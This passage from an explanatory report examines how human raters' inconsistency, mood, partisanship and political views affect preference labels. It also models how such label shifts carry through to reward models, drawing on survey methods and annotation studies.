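A rater who scores everything near 100 will look consistent because the scores have little room to vary. This would link consistency to high harm scores even if raters were equally reliable. Dividing by the rater's overall variation deals with the simplest version of this problem. If all of someone's scores fall between 95 and 100, they vary little both within themes and across random sets, so the ratio will be near 1.

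The correction fails for a rater who gives 100 to anything in a harmful theme and 0 to harmless prompts. Her scores don't vary within a harmful theme but vary widely overall, so she has a ratio of zero and looks perfectly consistent. Another rater might score five prompts in the same theme 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 according to how dangerous they are. She looks much less consistent, even if she would give the same scores a month later. Her average is also lower, because she distinguishes mild cases from severe ones. Part of the correlation could therefore come from how people use the scale.

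The 18.6% figure may combine two separate comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated majority votes by repeatedly drawing five raters, first from everyone and then from the more or less consistent half. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Those add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150 prompts. If the figure does combine the two, dropping the inconsistent half changes only about 11% of verdicts. Any smaller pool of raters would probably change some borderline verdicts, and the paper does not report how many would change after dropping a random half.

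The analysis shows that the choice of raters can change the verdict, but not that the more consistent half judged harm correctly or would repeat their own scores more reliably. Politics, demographics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in raters' ratios, so a developer could not use a background questionnaire to screen out raters with high ratios.

### Secretly swapped preferences

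In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold the preferences they have just expressed. The experiment adapts a method from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice. In the original study, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then sometimes showed them the other face and asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed 87% of the swaps.

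Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, shown side by side. For ten of the pairs, participants then had to explain their choice on a new page that showed only one answer, labeled as the one they had selected as better. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

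In 91% of the 200 cases, participants did not point out that their chosen answer had been swapped for the other one, and 39 of the 50 participants pointed out none of their four swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet, the participant praised it for giving specific and accurate information.

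The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps people failed to notice. Two language models read the explanations and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said this was not the answer they had chosen. Someone who noticed but didn't want to object would be counted as not noticing. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, including nine who never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations also matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, which suggests those participants remembered something of it.

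Many of the choices may also have been close. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. It is less surprising for people to forget which of two similar answers they preferred than to defend an answer they had firmly rejected.

The experiment shows that people will readily justify a preference they didn't express, so a sensible written explanation is weak evidence that the label behind it was firm. It doesn't measure within-rater consistency, because the swap happened after participants had chosen and Wu didn't ask them to choose from the same pair again. Wu also cites earlier research in which people who had accepted a swapped face tended to prefer that face in later choices, so a false belief about one's own preference can affect later preferences.

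### What inconsistency says about mood

These studies show that many judgements are open to influence. Some influences, such as the wording of a prompt or which page is on the left, have nothing to do with mood, but others are harder to distinguish from it. When a Bing judge began a session by grading a page "perfect", later pages were 47% more likely than usual to get the same grade, even though the pages came in random order. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which a first judgement becomes the reference point for later ones. A judge who started work in a generous mood would produce a similar pattern, but the first label's influence disappeared after about ten more labels, and a mood would probably last longer.

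Raters can also be inconsistent without any outside influence. A rater who has no preference between two answers may choose at random, and will then contradict herself half the time when she compares them again.

A low consistency score also would not show whether mood affected a rater's choices. Suppose she chooses the warmer of two answers 60% of the time in a good mood and 40% of the time in a bad one. If she judges the same pairs once in each mood, her two labels will match 48% of the time. If mood had no effect and she chose the warmer answer half the time on both occasions, they would match 50% of the time. A repeat test could hardly distinguish the two cases, even though mood moved her choices by 20 percentage points in the first. Researchers would have to record her mood on each occasion and compare how often she chose the warmer answer, which none of these studies did.

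## How are raters' partisanship and polarization measured?

A rater's politics are much easier to record than her mood. Political scientists have spent more than seventy years refining short questions about party and ideology, which a developer can add to a sign-up form. Choosing which questions to ask is harder, because party loyalty, political views and dislike of the other side differ and may affect labels differently. Researchers can also look for opposing camps of raters in the labels themselves.

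### The survey questions

The American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey, has asked about party in almost the same words since 1952: "do you usually think of yourself as a Republican, Democrat, independent, or what?" People who name a party then say whether they are strong or not very strong supporters. Everyone else says whether they feel closer to one of the parties. ANES turns the answers into a seven-point scale from strong Democrat (0) to strong Republican (6), with independents who lean neither way at 3 (DeBell, Krosnick and colleagues, 2009, *Clarification of “apolitical” codes in the party identification summary variable*).

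The follow-up question matters because many independents lean toward a party. In 1952, 299 of the 402 people in the three independent categories did. About 1 to 2% of respondents in most years count as "apolitical", and ANES has changed its rule for that category many times. For 1956 it kept only the summary codes, so nobody can redo that year's classification. A feedback study should keep raters' raw answers so that they can be reclassified if the rules change.

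To measure ideology, ANES asks people to place themselves on another seven-point scale, from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. *Ideological Identification* reproduces the question, which also lets people say they haven't thought much about it. Without that option, some people with no opinion would probably pick the middle and look like committed moderates.

Researchers can measure views in more detail with a battery of questions about specific policies, such as taxes, abortion and immigration, and average the answers. Someone who wants higher taxes and much less immigration might call herself a moderate on the ideology scale, but separate averages for economic and social questions would place her on the left for one and the right for the other. Batteries take longer, but researchers can choose questions on the same subjects as the answers that raters will compare.

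On the feeling thermometer, people rate the Democratic and Republican parties from 0 to 100 degrees, and ratings above 50 mean they feel favourable toward the party (Good Authority, *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further*, 2025). Affective polarization is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other. A rater who gives her own party 75 degrees and the other party 20 has a gap of 55, which is close to the 2020 ANES average of 51. The average was 24 in 1980.

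A rater who gives her own party 95 and the other party 40 also has a gap of 55, but she strongly likes her own party and only slightly dislikes the other. If dislike of the other party, rather than attachment to one's own, changes labels, the two raters may label responses quite differently. Researchers should therefore analyse the two ratings separately as well as the gap.

### Party, ideology and hostility

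The three measures are related but not interchangeable. Bankert and Zingher (2026) find that attachment to one's own party and hostility to the other are distinct across different ways of measuring them. The University of Arizona's summary of research on the subject reports that social identity explains hostility better than disagreement about issues does, so hostility can't simply be inferred from political views.

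A Democrat might hold conservative views on taxes and not mind Republicans. If she compares an argument for a tax cut with an argument against one, her ideology would probably predict her choice best. If both answers discuss a scandal involving a Democratic senator and one is more forgiving, her party may matter more. If the answers explain why people vote Republican, one sympathetically and the other with contempt, her lack of hostility might lead her to choose the sympathetic one. Researchers who recorded only her party would get at least two of these choices wrong or predict them for the wrong reason.

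Many comparisons group raters only by party. For example, Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* summarises how Democrats and Republicans judged the slant of 24 language models. Researchers can't tell from party labels alone whether a difference between the groups comes from party loyalty, political views or hostility towards the other party.

Druckman, Klar and colleagues report in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* that people who rate "Democrats" or "the Republican Party" on the thermometer tend to picture politically engaged ideologues, so their ratings exaggerate how much they dislike the other party's ordinary voters. This exaggeration may matter less for preference labels than for political science, because a language model's answer is more likely to mention a party's leaders and platform than its typical voter.

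*Beyond Valence* points out that the standard measures record how much people like or dislike a party but not how worked up they are about it, which matters for research on mood. Two raters may both give the other party 20 degrees on a feeling thermometer, even if one is calm and the other is furious. Campos and Federico (2026), in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, replace the single gap between party ratings with a three-part measure, which would help distinguish kinds of hostility. Researchers interested in momentary anger would still have to ask raters about it directly.

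### Cheering for one's side

People sometimes give a survey answer that makes their party look good even though they doubt it is true. Political scientists call this expressive responding. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) tested for this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* by paying some people for correct answers to factual questions, such as whether the deficit rose under a particular president.

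Their model shows why paying for correct answers might make partisans answer more honestly. Suppose a Democrat thinks the answer that flatters Democrats has probability p of being correct. A correct answer is worth 1 to her, and supporting her party by giving the flattering answer is worth c. She gives that answer if p + c is at least 1 − p, or equivalently if c is at least 1 − 2p. If p is 0.3, c has to be at least 0.4. A payment worth another 1 for a correct answer doubles that threshold to 0.8, so a Democrat whose c is 0.6 would switch to the answer she thinks is more likely to be correct.

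Paying for correct answers has no effect on a respondent who has no idea which answer is right. When p is 0.5, the threshold is zero with or without the money, so she may as well give the answer that favors her party. Bullock and colleagues therefore also paid some people for admitting that they didn't know. Paying for correct answers alone reduced the gaps between Democrats and Republicans by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other. Paying for "don't know" as well reduced them by about 80%.

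Later work suggests a smaller effect. *Partisan Expressive Responding* (Graham, 2026) reanalysed 44 studies and found that attempts to discourage cheering reduced partisan gaps by about 25% on average, from 19% of the answer scale to 14%. Some of those attempts were milder than payment, such as asking people to be honest, but payment on its own reduced the gaps by only about a third. Strong partisans did not clearly cheer more than weak ones, so a developer couldn't identify the raters who cheer by looking at the ends of the seven-point scale.

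Researchers also disagree about whether the payments stop people from lying or make them think harder and remember facts that are awkward for their party. Graham describes an experiment in which some people almost certainly lied. Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans picked Trump's obviously smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats.

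In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman (2022) call the evidence for insincerity on divisive subjects "limited and ambiguous". In their view, people often use factual claims interchangeably to justify a fixed allegiance, so someone who gives up one claim for money hasn't become any less partisan. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports a further study by Graham, in which partisan gaps in views of the economy after the 2024 election appeared to be sincere.

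All of these experiments used survey questions, not preference labels. A rater could cheer for her party in the same way by choosing an answer that flatters it when she thinks the other answer is more accurate. The reward model would learn the same thing from her label whether or not it was sincere. A developer could pay raters for accuracy on pairs that differ in a checkable fact, but not on pairs of opinionated answers, where there is no correct choice.

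### When to ask, and whom

Asking raters about politics just before a labelling task may change their labels by reminding them which side they are on. *Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding* finds this sort of influence in daily Gallup data, where other questions on the same survey affect how people describe their own finances, even though that subject is less politicised than the state of the national economy. The danger seems limited for the feeling thermometer itself. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023) concludes that priming by political questions does not explain the growth in hostility between the parties.

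The simplest way to limit priming is to ask about politics in a separate survey, days before or after the labelling. Political questions at the end of the same session can't affect the labels, but labelling fifty answers about immigration might change raters' feeling thermometer ratings. Researchers can measure the effect of priming by randomising the order, so that half the raters answer the political questions first.

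Online panels also include very few people from some groups. Graham could not calculate one of his measures for Black respondents because many of the studies had few or no Black Republicans. If a feedback study has 20 raters from a group that is evenly split between two responses, the observed share preferring one response will typically be off by about 11 percentage points by chance. Giving those raters more weight doesn't reduce this error because it adds no information about the group.

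American questions work poorly for raters in other countries. "Liberal" suggests the left in the United States, while Australia's Liberal Party is on the centre-right. Countries with many parties also have no single "other party" whose rating can be subtracted. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* converts thermometer ratings from different countries to a common 0–10 scale and uses a version of the gap designed for several parties. The choice of version can change the result a lot. If a voter rates her own party 8 and three others 6, 5 and 0, the gap is 4.3 when measured against the average of the others and 8 when measured against the party she likes least.

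### Finding camps in the labels

If several raters have judged each pair, a researcher can check whether their disagreements follow party lines. Ordinary measures of between-rater agreement can't do this, because they count a split between two united camps the same as a split among people who just can't agree. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, use a polarization index that separates the two. For two groups of annotators it is:

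P = ½ (a₁ + a₂) × (1 − a)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the levels of agreement within the two groups, and a is the level of agreement among all raters. The index is high only when raters agree within each group but disagree across groups.

Akhtar and colleagues calculate agreement by dividing a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the labels are from an even split, by the number of labels given. (The printed formula subtracts the result from 1, but their worked examples don't.) With only two possible labels, agreement equals the squared difference between their shares. If two of three raters choose answer A, agreement is (2/3 − 1/3)², or about 0.11. The table applies the index to three Democrats and three Republicans who compare answers A and B.

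| Democrats choose | Republicans choose | Agreement among all six | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | B, B, B | 0 | 1 |
| A, A, B | A, B, B | 0 | 0.11 |
| A, A, A | A, B, B | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| A, A, A | A, A, A | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same three-to-three split, but only the first has two camps.

With only six raters, a high value on one pair may be due to chance. If all six chose at random, P would equal 1 on about one pair in 32, or roughly 310 pairs in a dataset of 10,000. A researcher should average the index over many pairs and compare that average with the average after randomly shuffling the raters' party labels.

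Researchers can also use the index to search for camps when nobody has recorded the annotators' backgrounds. In *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection* (2020), Akhtar and colleagues tried every way of dividing the annotators of a set of tweets into two groups and kept the division with the highest average index. This method always produces a best division, even if there are no real camps. When annotators labelled tweets as racist or not, agreement was hardly higher within the two groups (0.22 and 0.25) than among all annotators (0.23), on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement. For homophobia the camps were a little clearer, with agreement of 0.40 and 0.39 within the groups and 0.35 overall. Even a clear division may not be political, so researchers would have to compare it with the annotators' answers to the party question.

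Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, offer a stricter test of whether known groups explain polarization. They measure an item's polarization by how prominent any second peak is in the distribution of its ratings. In a simulated example, ratings of a misogynistic comment score 0.62 for polarization overall, but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so gender explains part of the split. They then test whether a real group explains more of the polarization than random groups of the same size would.

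Researchers should compare Democrats' and Republicans' preferences item by item. Suppose Democrats prefer response A on a pair about one president and response B on a pair about another, while Republicans do the reverse. Combining the two pairs makes each party look evenly divided and hides the disagreement between them.

The method needs ratings on a scale, because ratings with only two options can't form two separate peaks. It could work on graded preferences like those from Anthropic's eight-point scale, if the developer kept the grades. It also needs up to about 20 annotators per item, whereas many language datasets have three to five. In two datasets with about five labels per comment, some comments stayed polarized no matter how Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos grouped the annotators. None of these measures work on a dataset with one label per pair.

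### Do both sides mean the same thing by "helpful"?

Two groups may disagree because they want different things from an answer or because they understand the instructions differently. Repeated items can't reveal how a consistent rater interprets "helpful", so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest three methods from psychology and survey research that might reveal it.

Differential item functioning analysis compares people from different groups who rate similarly overall. For example, a researcher might match Democrats and Republicans who call about 60% of all answers helpful. If the matched Democrats call 70% of the comforting answers helpful and the matched Republicans only 45%, comfort seems to count for more in the Democrats' idea of helpfulness.

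For factor analysis, raters would also score each answer on narrower qualities, such as how informative and how supportive it is. The researcher then checks whether ratings of "helpful" correlate with the same qualities in both groups. Neither statistical method can fully tell whether raters understand the word differently or prefer different answers, so interviews are useful. A rater who explains her choices aloud may say that she took "helpful" to exclude sympathy, or that she knew sympathy counted and disliked it anyway. Clearer instructions would help only in the first case.

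### Surveys before and after an election

Party identification changes slowly, so repeated surveys can distinguish lasting loyalty from a reaction to recent news, while a single survey can't. YouGov, a polling company, reports that the share of Americans who identify with or lean toward the Democratic Party fell by about seven percentage points over 20 years. A sudden change in labels around an election is therefore unlikely to come from raters switching parties.

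Feelings toward the parties don't always change suddenly either. The *Election 2024 Report* found no difference in overall affective polarization before and after that year's presidential election, although Democrats felt about 5% colder toward their own side afterwards and Republicans about 5% warmer toward the other side. Earlier studies of elections had mixed results. If half the raters warm by 10 degrees and half cool by 10, the average stays the same, so averages can also miss opposite changes.

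To apply this to feedback, researchers would have to follow the same raters over time and collect labels as well as survey answers. Suppose the gap between Democrats and Republicans in how often they choose the answer kinder to the president is 12 percentage points a month before an election, 20 points the week after, and 13 points three months later. Of the 20-point gap, about 12 points look like a lasting difference and the other 8 like a reaction that faded. A developer who collected labels only in the week after the election would treat all 20 points as lasting.

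If different raters took part each time, the change might come from who was working that week, which may also explain the drop in Bing's scores during the religious festival. Each round should use new but comparable pairs, so that raters don't repeat choices they remember. Some pairs should be about nonpolitical topics, such as cooking or travel. If raters on the losing side also started to choose differently between two recipes, their mood would be a more likely cause than their party.

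## Do people of different politics judge the same answers differently?

Liberals and conservatives rate some texts very differently and others almost identically. The gap is widest on subjects that already divide them, such as race, and its direction can change with the kind of text. Most of the evidence comes from people rating one text at a time. In the largest study of paired answers from language models, people judged which way the answers leaned politically.

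### Toxic posts

Researchers first studied political differences between raters in datasets of social media posts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Most projects averaged a few people's judgements of each post and treated the result as the correct label. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) notes that some teams chose crowd workers for their liberal ideology.

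In one study of how much raters' politics and beliefs matter, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five were prejudiced against Black people, such as one whose writer would rather not have a Black doctor. Another five were harmless and written in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The last five were harmless but contained swearing, including a complaint about mosquito bites. About 59% of the raters were liberal and 29% conservative.

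The table shows the correlations between conservatism and ratings. A correlation of −0.44 means that people one standard deviation more conservative than average tended to give ratings 0.44 standard deviations lower than average. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in people's average ratings that conservatism accounts for.

| Posts | Rating | Correlation with conservatism | Share of variation |
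|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Racist | −0.44 | 19% |
| Anti-Black | Offensive | −0.37 | 14% |
| Swearing | Offensive | 0.17 | 3% |
| African American English | Racist | 0.08 (borderline) | under 1% |

Conservatives were more lenient than liberals toward the anti-Black posts and stricter toward the swearing, so a developer couldn't correct for politics by adding a fixed amount to every conservative's ratings. The shares of variation are for averages over five posts, which smooth out the quirks of single ratings, so politics would explain less of the variation in individual labels.

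The participants also answered questions about seven attitudes, all of which predicted their ratings of the anti-Black posts. Three predicted racism ratings better than politics did. The strongest predictor was a scale of racist beliefs (−0.57), covering resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality. The other two were the belief that hate speech does harm (0.53) and support for unrestricted offensive speech (−0.47). Altruistic and empathetic people gave higher ratings, while people who valued tradition or "correct" English gave somewhat lower ones.

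The link with racist beliefs is partly circular. One of the five posts says that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. Someone who scores high on the scale probably agrees, and so is unlikely to call the post racist.

In the other study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white liberals, two white conservatives and two Black participants rated each post. Fewer attitudes predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts this time. People with more racist beliefs still rated them as less offensive and less racist, and people who thought hate speech was harmful rated them as more racist. The link with support for offensive speech was borderline. Empathy, altruism, traditionalism, views on correct English and politics had no clear association with the ratings.

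This study had less chance of detecting an effect of politics on ratings of anti-Black posts, because there were only 113 of them and the average participant rated about four. But conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The difference in racism ratings was more than twice as large for posts with a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. Conservatives may have been reacting partly to swearing, which these posts could also contain.

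### Election posts and vaccine comments

Raters' politics may affect only some of the labels they give, even when the text is about politics. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), crowd workers labelled social media posts about US elections. Their ideology was clearly associated with their use of the "speculation" label (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1). Party was only weakly associated with the "conspiracy" label (0.07), and use of the "satire" label did not differ notably between parties.

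Republicans and independents were more likely to use the "speculation" label, even though conservatives were less likely to.

*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) describes a similar exercise with comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Raters' party had a statistically significant effect on how they classified a comment's subject, but Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other on that label as much as raters did overall (0.51 in both cases, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Party had no clear effect on whether raters thought the writer was vaccinated or regretted it.

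Raters seem to divide along party lines when the label itself calls for a judgement on which the parties differ. Labelling whether a particular person has had the vaccine doesn't call for such a judgement, because it is a question of fact, even though vaccination is a divisive subject in the United States.

### Ratings of a language model's answers

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers from a language model. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

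All the prompts were about gender, and some were openly hostile to women. The researchers chose a model without safety filtering and told it to write some answers as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. This design left plenty of room for raters' politics to affect their ratings.

Conservatives rated the answers as more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did. Politics did not significantly predict ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping.

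The paper reports that conservatives rated answers as 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware, though its abstract attaches the 27.9% to emotional awareness. These figures are easy to misread because they are odds ratios, given in the detailed results as 1.279 and 1.271. If 50% of liberals agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, their odds of agreeing would be 1 to 1. The odds for conservatives would then be 1.27 to 1, which means about 56% would agree. That is a gap of about 6 percentage points, and it would be smaller if liberals were closer to unanimous.

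The size of the gap is also uncertain, since the published estimate and p-value for emotional awareness are compatible with anything from about 1 to 10 points. Ali and colleagues made ten political comparisons, comparing both conservatives and centrists with liberals on five qualities. After a strict correction for ten comparisons, neither of the conservative results would be significant at the usual 5% level.

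The estimated average difference between conservatives' and liberals' helpfulness ratings was almost exactly zero, and the data rule out a gap of more than about 5 points either way. But opposite differences on particular answers could cancel out. For example, conservatives might have rated the patriarchal answers less toxic than liberals did, and the answers promoting equality more toxic. The analysis allowed for some kinds of answer being more toxic than others, but not for the political gap varying by kind of answer.

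This limits what the results can show about preference labels. As with mood, a difference that applies equally to both answers in a pair doesn't change which one the rater chooses. Such a difference matters more when developers train on ratings of single answers, as Ali and colleagues later did.

### Which way do the answers lean?

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 contentious political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. The subjects included the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. They had Americans compare the answers in pairs and judge their political slant. The Polarization Research Lab reports 180,126 assessments from 10,007 people.

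Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both Democrats and Republicans judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The two parties differed mainly over how strong the slant was, with Republicans seeing a stronger one.

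In *AI's Political Architecture* (Free Systems), Hall describes a later round of the research, which covered five major models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats in every model, but Democrats also saw it in three.

People who agree that an answer leans left may still disagree about whether it is good. The later round therefore also compared quality ratings, which are closer to what a preference label records. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers that leaned their own way higher than the other party did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest.

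In the researchers' death penalty example, people judged an answer from one of Alibaba's models to be left-leaning, one from Amazon's Nova to be right-leaning and one from Google's Gemini to be neutral. If raters had to label which of the Alibaba and Amazon answers they preferred, Democrats and Republicans would probably disagree. Many in both parties would probably prefer the Gemini answer over either one.

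In an experiment in the original study, people found answers less biased and of higher quality when the researchers had instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Without such an experiment, the preference for unslanted answers could be partly circular, because people may call an answer slanted when they dislike it. Here the researchers decided which answers would be neutral, so raters' dislike can't explain the difference.

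Slant is only one thing a rater might consider. A Democrat who notices that an answer leans left may choose it anyway because it is clearer or better supported. To learn how much slant and quality each affect people's choices, researchers would have to vary the two separately and ask people which answer is better.

### Differences within a party

People with the same politics often disagree with each other. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement on toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that disagreement is probably due to individuals rating inconsistently, but much of it may reflect lasting differences between them.

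Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how well a rater's background predicts their labels. They trained a language model to predict about 147,000 labels from 2,614 American raters, who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite or positive texts were, and how safe conversations with AI were. The model received either the text alone or the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, an identity number for the rater, or both.

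The identity number improved predictions much more than the background details did, and the details added nothing useful once the model had the number. For raters whose other labels were in the training data, the details did improve predictions somewhat, but mainly when a rater had a unique combination of characteristics. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her just as her number would. For common combinations, the details gave no consistent improvement.

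Background details barely helped the model predict the labels of people whose labels it had not seen before. Orlikowski and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about identity numbers and demographics in 2023. They also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographic details improved predictions and identity numbers made them worse, so the result may depend on the dataset.

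Deng and colleagues (2023) analysed eight datasets and found that characteristics such as age, gender, income, education and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation between raters, according to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025).

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined four datasets of harmful language with more than 205,000 labels. In two of them, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, no rater characteristic, including politics, had a reliable effect on its own.

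An earlier analysis of the offensiveness dataset found effects of raters' backgrounds. Maurer and colleagues suggest that these effects may have disappeared in their own analysis because it gave each rater a separate baseline. Each of the 262 raters gave about 50 labels. If one conservative is strict, an analysis without separate baselines counts her 50 strict labels as 50 pieces of evidence about conservatives, when they are closer to one.

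Ideology did matter in combination with age in the hate speech dataset. Older conservatives gave lower ratings on average than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In a third dataset, the most consistent predictors were whether the rater thought the comment should be removed and whether they were fine with seeing it. Those questions are close to asking whether the comment is toxic, so it isn't surprising that they predicted the answer.

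These findings are compatible with the large political differences over anti-Black posts. Maurer and colleagues looked for effects across mixed collections of comments, where opposite effects can cancel out. Their method also pulls small or uncertain effects toward zero, so it could miss a modest one.

### Why a weak predictor can still bias the labels

Raters' politics can be almost useless for predicting one person's label and still change the overall result. Suppose 56% of conservatives and 50% of liberals prefer the warmer of two answers, and a developer uses equal numbers of both groups. Guessing that every rater prefers the warmer answer would be right 53% of the time. Knowing each rater's politics wouldn't improve that accuracy, because the warmer answer is at least as good a guess as the other one for both groups. Politics explains only about 0.4% of the variation in these labels.

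If the developer hires only conservatives, the warmer answer will win 56% of the time instead of 53%, and collecting more labels from conservatives won't remove the difference. Recruiting from one party can therefore skew the data even when party explains little of the variation in ratings because individual raters often differ from others in their party.

### Which prompts divide raters?

Raters are most likely to divide by politics when two answers take opposite sides of a dispute about values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Their judgements about prejudice, and about language that one side finds more offensive than the other, are also likely to differ. But raters from both parties may well choose the same answer to a political question if one answer is balanced and the other plainly partisan, or if one gets a checkable fact wrong.

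Liberals and conservatives probably judge a recipe or a piece of code in much the same way. The studies described here used sensitive or political material, so they don't test this directly. But even for answers about gender, the two groups gave nearly the same average helpfulness ratings, which makes a large gap on everyday subjects less likely.

An overall comparison can miss political differences between raters if only a small part of the dataset is divisive. If 5% of the pairs are political and the parties differ by 20 percentage points on those alone, the average gap across the whole dataset is only 1 point. The reward model would still learn how to score political answers mostly from those pairs, where the raters' party matters.

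## How much of a shift in labels reaches the reward model?

Some effects of a rater's mood never reach the reward model and others reach it almost in full, depending on whether the mood raises her opinion of both answers, makes her choices more random, or draws her toward one kind of answer. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a different result for each case, and the results of experiments in which researchers deliberately altered labels mostly match it.

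### What the formula predicts

Suppose a rater in an ordinary mood prefers answer A to answer B 80% of the time. The score gap r_A − r_B is then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

If a good mood adds the same amount m to a rater's opinion of both answers, the gap between them becomes (r_A + m) − (r_B + m), and m cancels. The effect of mood may not cancel when the answers are rated separately. If A deserves 68 out of 100 and B deserves 72, but a cheerful rater scores A and adds 7 points, A wins 75 to 72.

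Fatigue might make a rater's choices more random. If she chooses A over B 80% of the time when fresh and 60% when tired, and half her labels come from each condition, she chooses A 70% of the time overall. The gap between the two reward scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.85, but A still scores higher. If raters reverse a random share e of their labels, a preference of p becomes 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5). With 10% reversed, 80% becomes 74%, 55% becomes 54%, and 50% stays the same. The preferred response stays ahead as long as raters reverse fewer than half their labels.

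Stress might also make comforting answers more attractive to raters. If only answer A is comforting, its score rises by an amount b, and the gap between the answers becomes r_A − r_B + b. If both answers are equally comforting, b is added to both and cancels. The reward model therefore learns this preference for comfort only from pairs that differ in comfort.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared random and one-sided label errors in a simulation where they knew the true preference. They described that preference as a direction, meaning the relative weights of an answer's features. With correct labels, the fitted direction was about 9 degrees off. The average error rose to about 22 degrees when they reversed 10% to 40% of labels at random, and to about 34 degrees when the reversals depended on a feature unrelated to the true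 preference.

In theory, randomly reversing labels shrinks the scores without changing their direction, at least when the features are symmetrically distributed. The 22-degree difference therefore probably arises because a limited number of noisy labels is hard to fit accurately. More data would reduce that problem, but would not correct a change in direction caused by errors linked to the features.

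Random errors still do damage in practice. Luo and colleagues also used DPO to train a small language model on 19,852 comparisons after reversing some of the labels. They used a separate reward model to compare its answers with those of a version trained on the unaltered labels. The model won 45.9% of the time with 10% of the labels reversed, and 34.5% with 30% reversed. A variant of DPO that corrects for the known error rate recovered part of the loss, with win rates of 49.4% and 40.0%.

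### A worked example with strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk model a state that favours one kind of answer. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and put off practical advice. Suppose a share f of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain moves their preference for such answers by δ. The overall preference changes from p₀ to:

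p = p₀ + f × δ

If strain affects 20% of labels and makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose one of two responses, a 50–50 split becomes 53–47. The reward model's score gap between the responses moves from zero to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

These inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured f or δ among people who compare answers, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the real values could be very different. If 10% of labels were affected, with a 10-point shift, the preference would be 51% and the gap only 0.04.

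The shift would also vary with the prompt. Strain might matter a lot when a user writes about a death in the family and not at all when the user asks what a tariff is. The shift also couldn't be 15 points on every pair, because someone who already chooses the comforting answer 90% of the time can move only 10 points. It may be more realistic to assume that strain adds a fixed amount to the comforting answer's score, enough that a rater who would otherwise choose it 50% of the time chooses it 65% of the time. With 20% of labels affected, the reward model's gap would then move by about 0.10 on pairs where 90% of raters already preferred the comforting answer, and by about 0.15 where only 10% did.

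A change of 0.12 is about a ninth of the gap that a three-to-one majority produces, so it would rarely reverse a clear preference, though it would break a tie.

### Raters who share working conditions

Strain is likely to affect whole groups of raters who work for the same vendor. Survey researchers measure the consequences of such grouping with the design effect:

D = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

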